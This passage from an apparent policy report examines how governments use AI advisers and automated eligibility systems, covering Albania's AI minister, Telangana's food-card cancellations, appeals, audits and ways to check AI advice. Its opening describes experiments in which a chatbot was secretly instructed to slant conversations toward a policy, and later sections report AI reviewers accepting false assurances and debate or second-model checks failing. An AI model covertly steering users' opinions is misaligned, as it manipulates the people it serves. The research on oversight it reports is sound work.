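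One reason the secret campaign achieved so little is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never saw a mention. But the message also had little effect on those who received it, moving their opinions by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Velez and colleagues suggest that a brief mention in a conversation about something else is much weaker than a sustained discussion. The chatbot typically wrote 54 words on basic income in a secretly slanted conversation and 212 in the open one. An official drafting a basic income policy would raise the subject immediately and might discuss it for hours, which is more like the open conversation.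 The small effect is therefore reassuring about chatbots' influence on ordinary voters, but much less so about their potential influence on a planning department.

A smaller test in the same project is closer to the official's position. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to present it favourably or to weigh its benefits and harms. The favourable version moved opinions 0.168 standard deviations further than the balanced one, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later. The initial difference would move an average person to about the 57th percentile. Because the comparison was with balanced advice, it isolates the effect of the slant, which a ministry choosing between two suppliers would want to know.

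The effect is modest, and other influences on officials, such as colleagues, lobbyists and their own files, can offset it. Over hundreds of decisions, it could still shift policy in one direction. Both studies also used deliberate instructions to persuade, so they indicate what a supplier could do on purpose but provide little evidence about ordinary chatbots.

Chatbots may influence policy mainly through the text they supply, rather than by changing officials' opinions. An official can paste a slanted paragraph into a draft without being persuaded by it, much as somebody in South Africa apparently pasted in the false references. Neither study measured this effect.

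### Albania's AI minister

Albania has given a chatbot more formal standing than any other country has. The chatbot, Diella, began in January 2025 as an assistant on the government's online services portal. Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that the state information agency, AKSHI, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Diella is therefore an imported AI adviser with a local interface.

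In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella a minister. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), a law firm's note, describes its main job as overseeing public tenders by assessing each bid independently. Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption". The presidential decree was more cautious and made Rama directly responsible for Diella, according to the Tirana Times.

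On record, Diella has mostly helped people find services and documents on the portal. There is no public evidence that it has decided a tender. The government's own announcements place that work in the future:

- In Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister sets a target of bringing AI into procurement by the following autumn, apparently that of 2027.
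- In Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama announces that work on a new electronic procurement system is about to begin. Diella is to draw on more than 40 public registers and supervise steps from technical specifications to the evaluation of bids, while people will continue to make the decisions.

It is unclear who could check the work of Diella, Albania's AI minister. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that the government has promised auditable decisions without fully explaining how Diella will oversee tenders. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the agency behind Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. They have charged the agency's director and deputy director, and the investigation continues. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders,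 although Pérez's headline presents Diella as central to the affair.

The accusations still matter for any future audit because whoever writes a model's instructions can favour a bidder without paying anyone who scores the bids, and a uniform score from an AI minister may look more impartial than a committee's. A losing company could challenge a single result if it received the scores and the reasons. An auditor independent of both AKSHI and the prime minister would have to run the same bids through the system with the company names changed to find a consistent bias, much as AlgorithmWatch did with politicians' names.

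### When a chatbot is the best adviser available

The strongest reason for ministries to use chatbots is that many have nobody else to ask. The models named a specific weakness in the evidence in 235 of 240 answers to Okumura's academic questions. A ministry with no economist could get that kind of criticism in seconds if someone thought to ask for it. The models that out-argued champion debaters did so largely by supplying more information, which is useful when the information is sound.

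Staff at Zambia's statistics agency use 300-page manuals to turn people's descriptions of their jobs into official codes. The IGC worked with the agency to test GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, on answers that experts had already coded. The model classified industries and broad occupations better than the agency's human coders, and using it could save about 130 working days a year. Newer models would probably do better. Because experts can supply right answers for coding, the result is a better guide to clerical work than to policy advice.

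The right comparison for a chatbot's policy advice is what the ministry would do without it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a ministry takes 50 decisions a year and gets 55% of them right unaided. If it can afford a consultant for two of them, who is right 85% of the time, it makes about 28 good decisions. With a chatbot that is right 65% of the time, it would make about 32, and the chatbot is worth using if its accuracy is above roughly 56%. Cheap advice on every question can easily be worth more than excellent advice on two. Consultants also make mistakes, as Deloitte's report for the Australian government showed.

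The sum treats all decisions as equally important and assumes that someone could tell how often the chatbot was right. If two of the 50 decisions commit most of the budget, the consultant may be the better buy, and a ministry can use both. A small planning office that would otherwise get no advice is probably right to use a chatbot for most questions. But for a decision like Kenya's insurance premiums, which affects millions of households and is hard to reverse, the ministry should pay for someone who will ask what the briefing leaves out.

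## Making AI advice cheaper to check

Few ministries can pay somebody to question every briefing, so the effort of checking matters. If checking an answer takes about as much work as producing it unaided, checking saves no work, and a busy official will either do the job alone or accept the machine's answer. People catch more errors when checking is much easier than doing the task.

### The maze experiments

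*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only its answer, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route crossed a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake without solving the maze.

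In the smallest mazes the highlighted route made no difference, since solving one was about as easy as checking the route. In the largest, 50 squares by 50, it made people less likely to accept a wrong answer. Writing the route as a list of turns did not help, probably because people had to trace every turn themselves. In a small follow-up the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. Paying 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer also reduced over-reliance.

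The AI in these mazes always gave itself away, which real advisers don't do. Still, the results suggest that skipping checks is partly a response to cost and reward. Suppose a check takes v minutes and always finds an error if there is one, while an error that gets through costs the official L minutes of extra work later. If p is the adviser's accuracy, checking is worth the official's time only when

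(1 − p)L > v.

If L, the loss from acting on wrong advice, is 60 minutes and the adviser is right 80% of the time, a check is worth up to 12 minutes. If the adviser is right 98% of the time, a check is worth just over one minute. Checks therefore have to get quicker as advisers improve, or officials will stop making them. In a welfare office, the applicant usually suffers the consequences of an error, so L may be close to zero for the official.

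*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) sorted 29 earlier results by whether the AI's explanation let people verify its answer. Explanations seemed to help people and AI together do better than either alone in only five results, the same five in which people could verify the answer. Most of the other explanations showed which facts had influenced the AI's answer, but not whether the answer was right.

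Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves, knowing the results, and at least one of the five is doubtful. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed its data in *Confirmation bias* and found that people did worse on factual questions when they asked the AI more than one question. Many participants may have answered when they knew and copied the AI when they didn't, which is sensible but involves no checking.

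Some answers are also only partly checkable. A highlighted route proves that an exit can be reached, but not that no other exit is closer. Similarly, a briefing that shows a policy is legal and affordable doesn't show that it is better than the alternatives.

### Quoted sources beside each claim

The ministry can require its AI tool to print the exact source sentence next to each claim, along with where to find it. An official can then find the sentence in the document and decide whether it is enough to confirm the claim. In Fok and Weld's examples, a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm where Einstein was born, but a few highlighted phrases can't show whether a film review is favourable, because the rest of the review may say the opposite.

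Checkers need to confirm that a cited source supports the claim as well as that it exists. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,140 citations that 15 models gave when answering questions about Colombian law without web access. An AI judge classified 53.2% as correct, 45.2% as real legal provisions that did not support the claim, and 1.6% as nonexistent. Lawyers and law students who checked a sample agreed with the judge's warnings about bad citations 91% of the time. A search for nonexistent sources, like the one that exposed South Africa's draft policy, would have caught only about one in 30 of the faulty citations.

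The best model got about 90% of its citations right and the worst 23%, so a ministry's choice of model matters a lot. The ministry also needs someone who can read the law in question, though not necessarily a technical specialist. Checking citations works best on a closed collection, such as the country's own statutes and circulars. It fails when a provision is quoted correctly but a later law has changed it, or when the tool leaves out the exception that decides the case.

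### Calculations an official can rerun

When a claim rests on numbers, the adviser can provide the data, formula and steps in a spreadsheet or short program. An official can run it on the ministry's own computer, then change an input to see whether the result moves as it should. Much like the highlighted route in the maze, this makes the answer easier to check, because following a calculation is usually much easier than designing one. The reporters who rebuilt Kenya's premium model did a harder version of this check.

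A rerun catches bad arithmetic and invented figures. It would not have caught the problem in the fertiliser example, where every figure was correct, and it can't show that a formula suits the person it is applied to. An applicant who had the weights of Jordan's formula could confirm the sum, but not that the score reflected how poor their family was.

The ministry needs someone comfortable with spreadsheets, and it needs to hold the data. Togo's ministry did not hold the phone records. An official who can't read the program may also mistake a repeated answer for a confirmed one. Calculating one household's result by hand and comparing it with the program's is an easy safeguard.

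### Deciding before seeing the advice

An official can also record an answer before seeing the AI's, then choose whether to change their own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

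| Share who picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice delayed or requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Slowing people down made them much better at resisting wrong advice, although they still did worse on those questions than people with no AI. Their overall score did not rise because, judging from the figures, they lost about five points on the questions where the AI was right. The three ways of slowing people down did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that committing to an answer first is better than just waiting for the AI's.

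A first answer is also a useful check only if it is fairly likely to be right. The physicians in Chanda's study mostly kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong, but they were usually right unaided. Recchia and colleagues tested 192 people on questions about medicine, law and the grammar of an invented language. Participants answering alone were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing between two options. After talking to an AI that was right 75% of the time, they were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better to copy its answers.

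Having officials commit to an answer before they see the advice takes the most staff time of these techniques, because they do the whole task themselves. A Polish counsellor with seven minutes per person could not have done it for everyone. An office could do it for a random tenth of its cases and for decisions that are hard to reverse. The random tenth would also give managers a record of what staff decide without the machine, which the job centres never had. If staff come to see the first answer as a formality, they will type in anything to reach the advice.

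### A test set of local cases

Each of these checks covers one answer. To learn how often the adviser is wrong, a ministry can collect past cases whose correct answers it has established by other means, run them through the adviser and count the errors.

The Colombian study shows how much of this work non-programmers can do. Law students and a legal team wrote 1,084 questions. Three specialist lawyers and a legal assistant reviewed them, keeping 1,042 and editing 93% of those at least once. On the 305 multiple-choice questions, the models scored between 58% and 91% and were weakest in procedural and administrative law, which a ministry would probably use most.

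Suppose a ministry tests a benefits adviser on 200 randomly chosen households whose eligibility caseworkers have confirmed by visiting them. The adviser is right on 170, or 85%. If the ministry had drawn a different 200 households, it would have got a slightly different figure. The standard error, which measures this variation, is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) = 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points. Going about two standard errors either way gives a range of 80% to 90%. The Wilson interval, which Manrique and colleagues also use and which is more reliable when a share is close to 0 or 1, is

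[s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where s is the share correct, n the number of cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from 79.4% to 89.3%.

That is precise enough for several decisions. If the vendor had promised 95% accuracy, the ministry could reject the claim, because a tool that accurate would make 30 or more mistakes in 200 cases less than once in a million tests. The whole range also lies between the two illustrative review thresholds calculated earlier, 67% for the non-expert and 92% for the expert, so the ministry should have its experienced caseworkers review the advice and should not expect untrained reviewers to improve it.

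The test is much less precise for particular groups. Suppose 60 of the 200 households are eligible and the adviser wrongly refuses 12 of them. The exclusion error is 20%, but the interval runs from 12% to 32%. Exclusion error matters more than overall accuracy in a programme meant to reach poor families, so the ministry should include more eligible households in the sample and correct for that when it calculates overall accuracy. Estimating overall accuracy to within two percentage points would take about 1,200 cases. Small differences between rival products are even harder to detect. The Colombian study, with 305 questions, was too small to distinguish models that scored 86.9%, 85.9% and 85.6%.

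If a caseworker needs two hours to establish one household's true circumstances, 200 cases take 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work. A poor ministry can often spare that time more easily than it can hire a data scientist.

The arithmetic accounts only for chance, and the way the ministry chooses its cases can distort the result more. Old files are a poor source if officials investigated only suspicious claims, or if the answers recorded as correct came from the tool being tested. If the caseworkers who supplied the answers are wrong 5% of the time, even a perfect adviser would score about 95%. The vendor must not see the cases beforehand.

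The questions also have to resemble the real work. The models in the Colombian study did much worse when they had to write an answer than when they chose one from a list. None scored above 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1 for agreement with an expert's written answer. Marking written answers is slow, and an AI marker is only a partial substitute for human experts. The study's AI marker ranked the models much as the experts did, but it rated only 8.8% of the sampled answers useful to a practising lawyer, while the experts rated 41.8% useful.

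The result applies only to the version the ministry tested, so somebody has to run the cases again after each update. With a cryptographic proof of which model ran, the ministry could confirm that the supplier had not swapped the model, but not that its advice was good.

### A second model as checker

A second AI can review the first one's answer at almost no cost and without an expert, and an official then reads only the cases where the two disagree. The traffic light in the second Lahore trial is a version of this technique with three checkers.

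Checking one model's advice against another's works to the extent that the models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models answering questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. The two best products a ministry can buy may therefore make many of the same mistakes.

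The Colombian models agreed even more closely, choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, which is true for a ministry that already knows which model is best. But the average model scored only about 75%, so a ministry that has tested nothing would do much better with the vote than by picking a product at random.

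Shared errors also distort audits. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading another's work overrates weaker models because it marks mistakes they both make as correct, and underrates stronger models because it marks correct answers as wrong.

AI auditors can also defer to other machines. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested whether AI models could find security flaws in computer code when given notes from an automatic analysis tool, some of them false. False assurances that a safety check existed cut the detection of real flaws by 11 percentage points for one model, and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven others. False alarms about missing checks never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

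If the same thing happens with case files, an AI reviewer will probably question a note that a family's papers are incomplete but accept a note that its income has already been verified. Telling the reviewer to treat the notes as unproven claims seemed to work at first, but failed on new examples. Checking each claim in a separate request, then showing the reviewer which ones had failed, raised one model's accuracy by 12 points where the assurances were false. A second model gained half as much, which could be due to chance.

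The second model should be given the original documents and one claim at a time, without the first model's conclusion. Okumura similarly suggests having one model propose policy advice and another look for weaknesses in the causal argument, but tested only whether a model would reconsider its own answer.

### Debate before a non-expert judge

In a debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers and a non-expert judge picks the winner. Each copy can help itself win by exposing the other's errors, so the judge does not have to find them alone. The technique rests on the hope that it is easier to refute a lie than to tell a convincing one.

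Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser assigned to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The table shows how accurate judges were before and after each format in two studies. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used claims about ten little-known technologies and had 507 participants across its five experiments with human judges.

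| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 claims | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| People, little-known technologies | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, little-known technologies | 85.3% → 78.9% | 84.4% → 76.6% |

Debate did better with human judges in both studies, but the evidence in the second row is weaker than it looks. Each question had two possible answers, and Carro and colleagues had chosen about half the participants because they started with a false belief about the topic. Random guessing would have raised the score from 41% to 50%. The final score of 57.6% is 53 people out of 92, and a group that size would do at least that well by guessing about one time in eleven.

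A ministry also needs a different baseline. Its adviser is not wrong half of the time, so debate has to beat simply asking the model. In the same study, five leading commercial models answered the technology questions correctly 85% to 93% of the time without a debate. An official who copied any of them would have done far better than the people who judged a debate. The case for debate is stronger where nobody can trust the model to give its honest best answer, but that is not true of most questions in a benefits office.

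Recchia and colleagues used the more relevant baseline. They showed half of their participants the AI's arguments for both answers before the conversation. These participants did better than the others when the AI was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but this difference could be due to chance, and the AI alone scored 75%. The arguments were not a full debate, since neither side could reply to the other.

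In earlier experiments, according to Carro and colleagues, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, as in the best-known experiment, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four kinds of oversight in which debate did best, but every method's success rate fell as the supervised system grew stronger.

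Judges who are not experts are the weak point. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an AI arguing for a false answer was as persuasive as one arguing for a true answer when listeners were unsure. The false answer was less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. The AI had no opponent in those conversations, and an opponent's reply may give the true answer some advantage, but most judges in a ministry without specialists will be unsure.

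Replacing the official with a cheaper AI judge is risky. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

A ministry that tries debate can run it with an ordinary subscription and about ten minutes of reading per question. It should collect several officials' verdicts separately. In the technology study, the accuracy of votes weighted by confidence rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, and a group discussion after the debate did not improve it further. Officials should treat hesitation as a reason to refer the question elsewhere. Three quarters of the participants who were at least 85% sure after the debate were right, but only 28% of all participants were that sure.

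*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats the person as a checker who makes mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. None of the ministries described so far is known to have measured either rate. A ministry could do so with the 200 test cases. It could give officials the adviser's answers, including the 30 wrong ones, with quoted sources for some officials and a debate for others, and count how many wrong answers each group accepts. Thirty errors would give only a rough estimate, so planting more, as the researchers in Lahore did, would help.

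## Checks from outside the ministry

A system can correct its mistakes even if its officials can't tell good advice from bad, as long as someone else can find the mistakes. Families know more about their own circumstances than any database records, and an auditor can test a sample of decisions even if the caseworkers are unskilled. Neither check requires more skill from officials, but each misses whole classes of error.

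### What an appeal requires

Contestability is the ability of affected people to learn of a decision, challenge it and have it changed. In *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), Lyons and colleagues studied what people thought this would require. They read 116 public submissions on the Australian government's proposed AI ethics principles and analysed the 65 that mentioned appeals or remedies.

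Together, the submissions describe the steps in challenging a decision. The person affected has to know that the decision was made and that they can challenge it. They need an explanation good enough to judge whether a challenge is worthwhile, a clear way to ask for a review, and some redress at the end, such as a new decision or compensation. A government also has to settle who may bring a challenge, and several submissions supported allowing class actions or letting other people act for the person affected. Most of the submissions came from universities and companies, so they may not reflect the views of welfare applicants.

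Alfrink and colleagues want people to be able to object much earlier. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) defines contestable AI systems as "open and responsive to human intervention, throughout their lifecycle". The group's framework lists five features of the system and six practices for its developers. The group also sees disputes as information that developers can use to improve the system.

*Governing with AI*, by Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues, reports that only 35 countries have frameworks for redress when a government AI system harms someone. It recommends copying the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, where a person can lodge an "AI objection" that sends an automated decision back to a human without putting the objector at a disadvantage.

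Appeals mainly reveal wrongful refusals, because a family that receives a benefit by mistake has no reason to complain. Appeals also rarely address a bad goal, because the reviewer checks whether the office applied its rule correctly. A Jordanian woman with a Syrian husband and three children would lose an appeal over her household size, because the rule counts her as a household of one. Changing the rule usually takes a collective challenge, like the one that ended Poland's profiling scheme.

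The number of successful appeals is also a poor measure of how many people the office has wrongly refused. If W people are wrongly refused, a share a of them appeal and a share s of those win, the office sees

W × a × s

corrections. With invented figures, 1,000 wrongful refusals, a 40% appeal rate and a 50% success rate produce 200 corrections. So do 4,000 wrongful refusals with an appeal rate of 10%. The second system does four times the damage, and its appeal statistics look the same because its applicants are poorer, busier or less well informed.

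### How Telangana cancelled food cards

In Telangana, a southern Indian state of more than 30 million people, poorer families hold cards that let them buy subsidised grain. A cardholder could buy rice for one rupee a kilogram when the market price was about 40. Families lose the right to a card if their income is above a limit, if they own a four-wheeled vehicle, or if a member has a regular job or owns a business such as a shop.

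Officials used to check these conditions through visits and documents. In 2016 the state began using Samagra Vedika, a system developed by Posidex Technologies and first used by the Hyderabad police to profile people of interest. Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation by The Reporters' Collective for Al Jazeera, describes how it works. The system searches as many as 30 government databases for records of the same person. Because spellings of names and addresses vary, it uses machine learning to match the records. If a matched record fails one of the conditions, the system marks the family as ineligible.

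Officials were still supposed to verify each claim in person, but they had to look at the system's result before deciding. Only officials who went against the result had to give reasons and evidence.

Bismillah Bee, a widow in her sixties, lives with 12 relatives in three rooms in a Hyderabad slum. The state cancelled her card in 2016 and rejected her application for a new one in 2021, saying the family owned a car. The system had confused her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller who was still alive then, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. A local charity, ASEEM, helped Bee find the car's registration number and its real owner. The officials accepted that the match was wrong but refused her again because they said the family's income was too high. The reporters found that this was untrue.

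Automation bias could explain the first refusal but not the second, because someone who had merely trusted the machine would have restored the card once the error was plain. The state had presented the cancellations as savings from removing fraudulent claimants, and Posidex advertises savings of a few hundred crore (several billion) rupees a year. S. Q. Masood, an activist who works with ASEEM, thinks the government aimed to remove as many people as possible.

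Many cancellations can be mistakes even when the matching system is accurate, because most cardholders really are poor. In an invented example, suppose the system checks a million cards, 5% of the families own a disqualifying car, and the system is right 95% of the time for both owners and non-owners. It correctly flags 47,500 of the 50,000 owners. It also wrongly flags 47,500 of the other 950,000 families, so half of the cancellations are mistakes.

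Telangana said that it linked a car or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5% of cases and had corrected most of these errors. That rate is alarming rather than reassuring if "cases" means all the families the system checked, not just those it flagged. David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty International, told the reporters that governments have a reason to loosen the matching, because they have to show that the system finds enough fraud to justify its cost. Looser matching finds more fraud but also flags more innocent families.

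### What the Supreme Court ordered and what the checks found

Masood took the state to the Telangana High Court, which dismissed the petition in March 2021 because the government had lifted its COVID-19 lockdown. In *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana*, an order dated 27 April 2022, the Supreme Court of India called the High Court's reasoning "cryptic" and recorded the complaint that the state had cancelled 1.9 million cards without hearing the cardholders. The judges told the state to verify all the cancelled cards in the field and to consider cardholders' complaints without undue delay. They also required the state's most senior official to explain under oath what checks, if any, preceded the cancellations.

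The latest public figures run to July 2022:

| Stage | Number | Share of cancelled cards |
|---|---|---|
| Cards the state had cancelled | about 1.9 million | 100% |
| Applications for a new check | 491,899 | 26% |
| Applications processed | 205,734 | 11% |
| Applications approved | 15,471 | 0.8% |

The reporters divided the number of approved applications by the number processed and concluded that the state had wrongly cancelled at least 7.5% of the cards. That percentage applies only to families whose applications the state had processed. If the state approved the remaining applications at the same rate, about 37,000 families would get their cards back, or 2% of those who lost them. If families who never applied had been wrongly removed just as often, about 143,000 families would have wrongly lost their cards.

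Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Some families didn't apply because they knew they were ineligible or because the card was a duplicate. Others may never have heard about the new check, or may have given up. A refusal doesn't prove that the cancellation was right, and an approval in 2022 doesn't prove that it was wrong, since the family could have become poorer in the meantime. Parasa, a fact-checker, cites newspaper reports of 95,040 deletions in Medchal district, of which verification restored about 983, or 1%. That is a share of all the deleted cards, so it is comparable to the statewide figure of 0.8%, not to the 7.5%.

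The court had ordered checks on every cancelled card, but the published results cover only families who came forward. The state processed more than 200,000 applications and still can't say how often the cancellations were wrong. Visits to a random sample of 1,000 of the 1.9 million households would have been enough to estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points, with some gaps where families had moved or died.

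The state's IT secretary, Jayesh Ranjan, said that the system's efficiency at filtering out spurious applications had risen from 84% to as much as 95%, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*. That figure does not show how many valid applications the system also rejects. Ranjan's stronger argument is about the earlier in-person checks, which depended on officials' discretion and, he says, led to corruption. India's food programme does lose grain to theft, and one refused family bought the same subsidised rice from dealers who had siphoned it off.

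Families who won a challenge did not always get food as a result. Maher Bee's family was denied a card over a car they did not own, and her husband, who has a paralysed leg, cannot drive. In November 2023 the High Court ruled that she was eligible for a card, but only when the state next issued them. The state began handing out more than 560,000 new cards in July 2025, ending an 11-year wait for many families, according to South First's *No bribes, no brokers*. The largest correction therefore came from the government's decision to issue cards again, which no individual appeal could have forced.

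Both court cases were about families who had lost a card or been refused one. Families who may have kept a card by mistake had no reason to petition, and the judges did not consider whether owning a car should disqualify a family.

### What to publish

Claimants can't contest a decision without knowing how the state reached it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that American agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" for every AI system they rely on to make rules or decide cases. It would record the system's purpose, data, measured error rates for different groups, every later change, and any limits the vendor has placed on disclosure. Courts would treat the dossier as part of the official record, so a claimant could argue that the agency had tested the system badly. If an update noticeably changed who gets a benefit, the agency would have to announce and explain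 it.

The most useful thing to publish depends on how the system fails. For a proxy means test, it is the weights and the survey behind them, because outsiders can use these to measure the errors. Kenya's Ombudsman got the Authority to release its formula, but reporters still had to estimate the weights.

Telangana refused Bismillah Bee a food card after one man's name was wrongly matched to another man's car. To challenge the error, she needed the car's registration number. Publishing weights would not have helped her, and the conditions for a food card were already public. A refusal letter that named the record behind the decision would let each family make a check that the state lacks the resources to make for everyone. The state could hide part of the other person's details to protect their privacy.

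The problem with a chatbot may be the evidence it leaves out. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) suggests that tools which search documents before answering should save a list of what they found but did not use, so that a reviewer can look for patterns in the omissions. The list would show whether a briefing had dropped the strongest opposing study, but only if the search had found that study.

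If a government published its formula, some applicants would hide their radios and the formula would become less accurate, which is the usual objection to publishing. But secrecy did not stop applicants in Jordan from guessing at the rules and changing their answers, sometimes in ways that could hurt their own chances. A government could publish each set of weights after selecting households, then revise them before the next round.

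Vendors often object too, because they regard the design as a trade secret. Caputo answers that a court can show the details to a challenger's experts in confidence, and that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not decide people's rights.

### Timing the officials

Caputo also proposes that auditors randomly sample officials' decisions on AI recommendations and check how long each one took. An official who approves cases faster than anyone could read them is not reviewing them. Caputo would also track override rates to find officials who never reject a recommendation or seem to do so at random. For the most serious decisions, officials would have to write down their reasons for agreeing with the AI as well as for disagreeing, which would have removed the uneven burden of justification in Telangana.

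An auditor can measure how quickly officials decide using only the times at which each official opened and closed a file, without access to the model or knowledge of the right answers. These times give an upper bound on c, the share of cases that officials check. If comparing a file with the AI's recommendation takes at least four minutes, and 70% of approvals took less, then officials checked at most 30% of those cases.

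This means accuracy is at most about 82% for the expert reviewers in the model from the opening section, who could raise it from 80% to 88% by checking everything. A ministry with such staff should find out why they are rushing. For the non-experts, accuracy is about 78% when they check 30% of cases and would fall to 74% if they checked every case, so punishing them for fast approvals would make decisions worse. An audit of speed shows whether officials are checking, but the ministry needs a separate test to learn whether their checking helps.

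Officials may approve a tool's advice quickly because they are overworked rather than because they trust it. Polish counsellors were rushed because they had too many people to see, regardless of the software. Comparing approval times before and after a tool is introduced would help to separate automation bias from overwork. If officials spent three minutes on a file both before and after, the tool did not cause the quick approvals.

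Officials could also defeat the audit by leaving files open while they do something else. A more reliable audit has a second caseworker decide a small random sample of the same cases without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. This costs more, but it finds both wrongly accepted and wrongly refused families without anyone having to complain first.

Caputo wants courts to presume that the technical side of an agency's decisions is reasonable if the agency has tested and monitored its AI system and independent auditors have confirmed this. Caputo calls this "deference to audit". It could work in the United States, which has a congressional audit office, inspectors general and a federal centre for testing AI, although Caputo thinks even these need more technical staff. In a country without such bodies, an agency might earn the same presumption from an incompetent audit.

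### Borrowing auditors from abroad

Countries with few specialists could share them. Régis and colleagues observe that governments often have to rely on a vendor's own assessment of its product because they are too small to negotiate anything better. They suggest that several governments buy together, as some did for vaccines, and demand the right to audit as a condition of the sale. They also propose joint regional support teams and shared evaluation reports. They cite X-Road, an Estonian-led system for exchanging data between public bodies that 20 countries now use, as a successful example of sharing. However, X-Road works much the same in any country, whereas an AI adviser's error rate in Estonia is a poor guide to its error rate in Ghana.

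The help available so far is mostly advice and training:

- UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, runs a network called AI Ethics Experts Without Borders. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* describes it as on-demand support for governments, based on assessments of a country's readiness for AI and of the ethical impact of particular systems. The European Commission provides €4 million for supporting the poorest countries with AI strategies and laws, according to a notice on the GCED Clearinghouse.
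- UNESCO has trained judges, prosecutors and court staff in more than 165 countries to deal with AI, and a separate funded fellowship trains public officials, as the ITU reports. Trained judges could make appeals more effective, even where ministries remain weak.
- The INTOSAI Development Initiative (IDI) supports national audit offices, mainly in developing countries. IDI's *AI & Tech in Audit* (2026) announces a programme in which 75 auditors and technology specialists, in 15 teams, will spend about six months building tools for audit work.

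None of this gives a ministry a team it can call in to measure how often its welfare formula is wrong. IDI's mandate includes auditing the AI that governments use, but all ten tracks of its 2026 programme are about using AI in audits, for example to read hospital records or spot rigged tenders. An audit office that adopts such tools will face automation bias too, because a busy auditor may never look at a contract the tool doesn't flag.

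Audit offices are still promising candidates for this work because most countries already have one, they can usually demand records from ministries, and they answer to parliament. Most of the work in testing a welfare formula is finding out each family's true circumstances, which only local staff can do. A shared specialist could design the sample and check the arithmetic for several countries in a year.

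Little money is available to support audit offices in developing countries. Saudi Arabia's audit office has given $1 million a year since 2020, or $7 million by 2026, according to INTOSAI Journal's *Q1 2026- INCOSAI XXV* (2026). By comparison, Jordan could earn $10 million from the World Bank just for revising its formula after an evaluation.

### Whether a paid auditor is independent

Whoever pays for an audit may have an interest in the result. UNESCO's network includes experts who work in the private sector, and some of their employers may sell to governments. In Jordan, the World Bank both financed the programme and evaluated the formula. A lender that has promoted a method for decades would find it awkward to report that the method fails.

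Auditors do not always write what their funders want. IDinsight criticised the premium model that its Kenyan client was about to launch, and the builders of Togo's model published a comparison that did not always favour their own method. The findings did little good, because Kenya launched its model anyway and Togo's results came out after the payments had ended.

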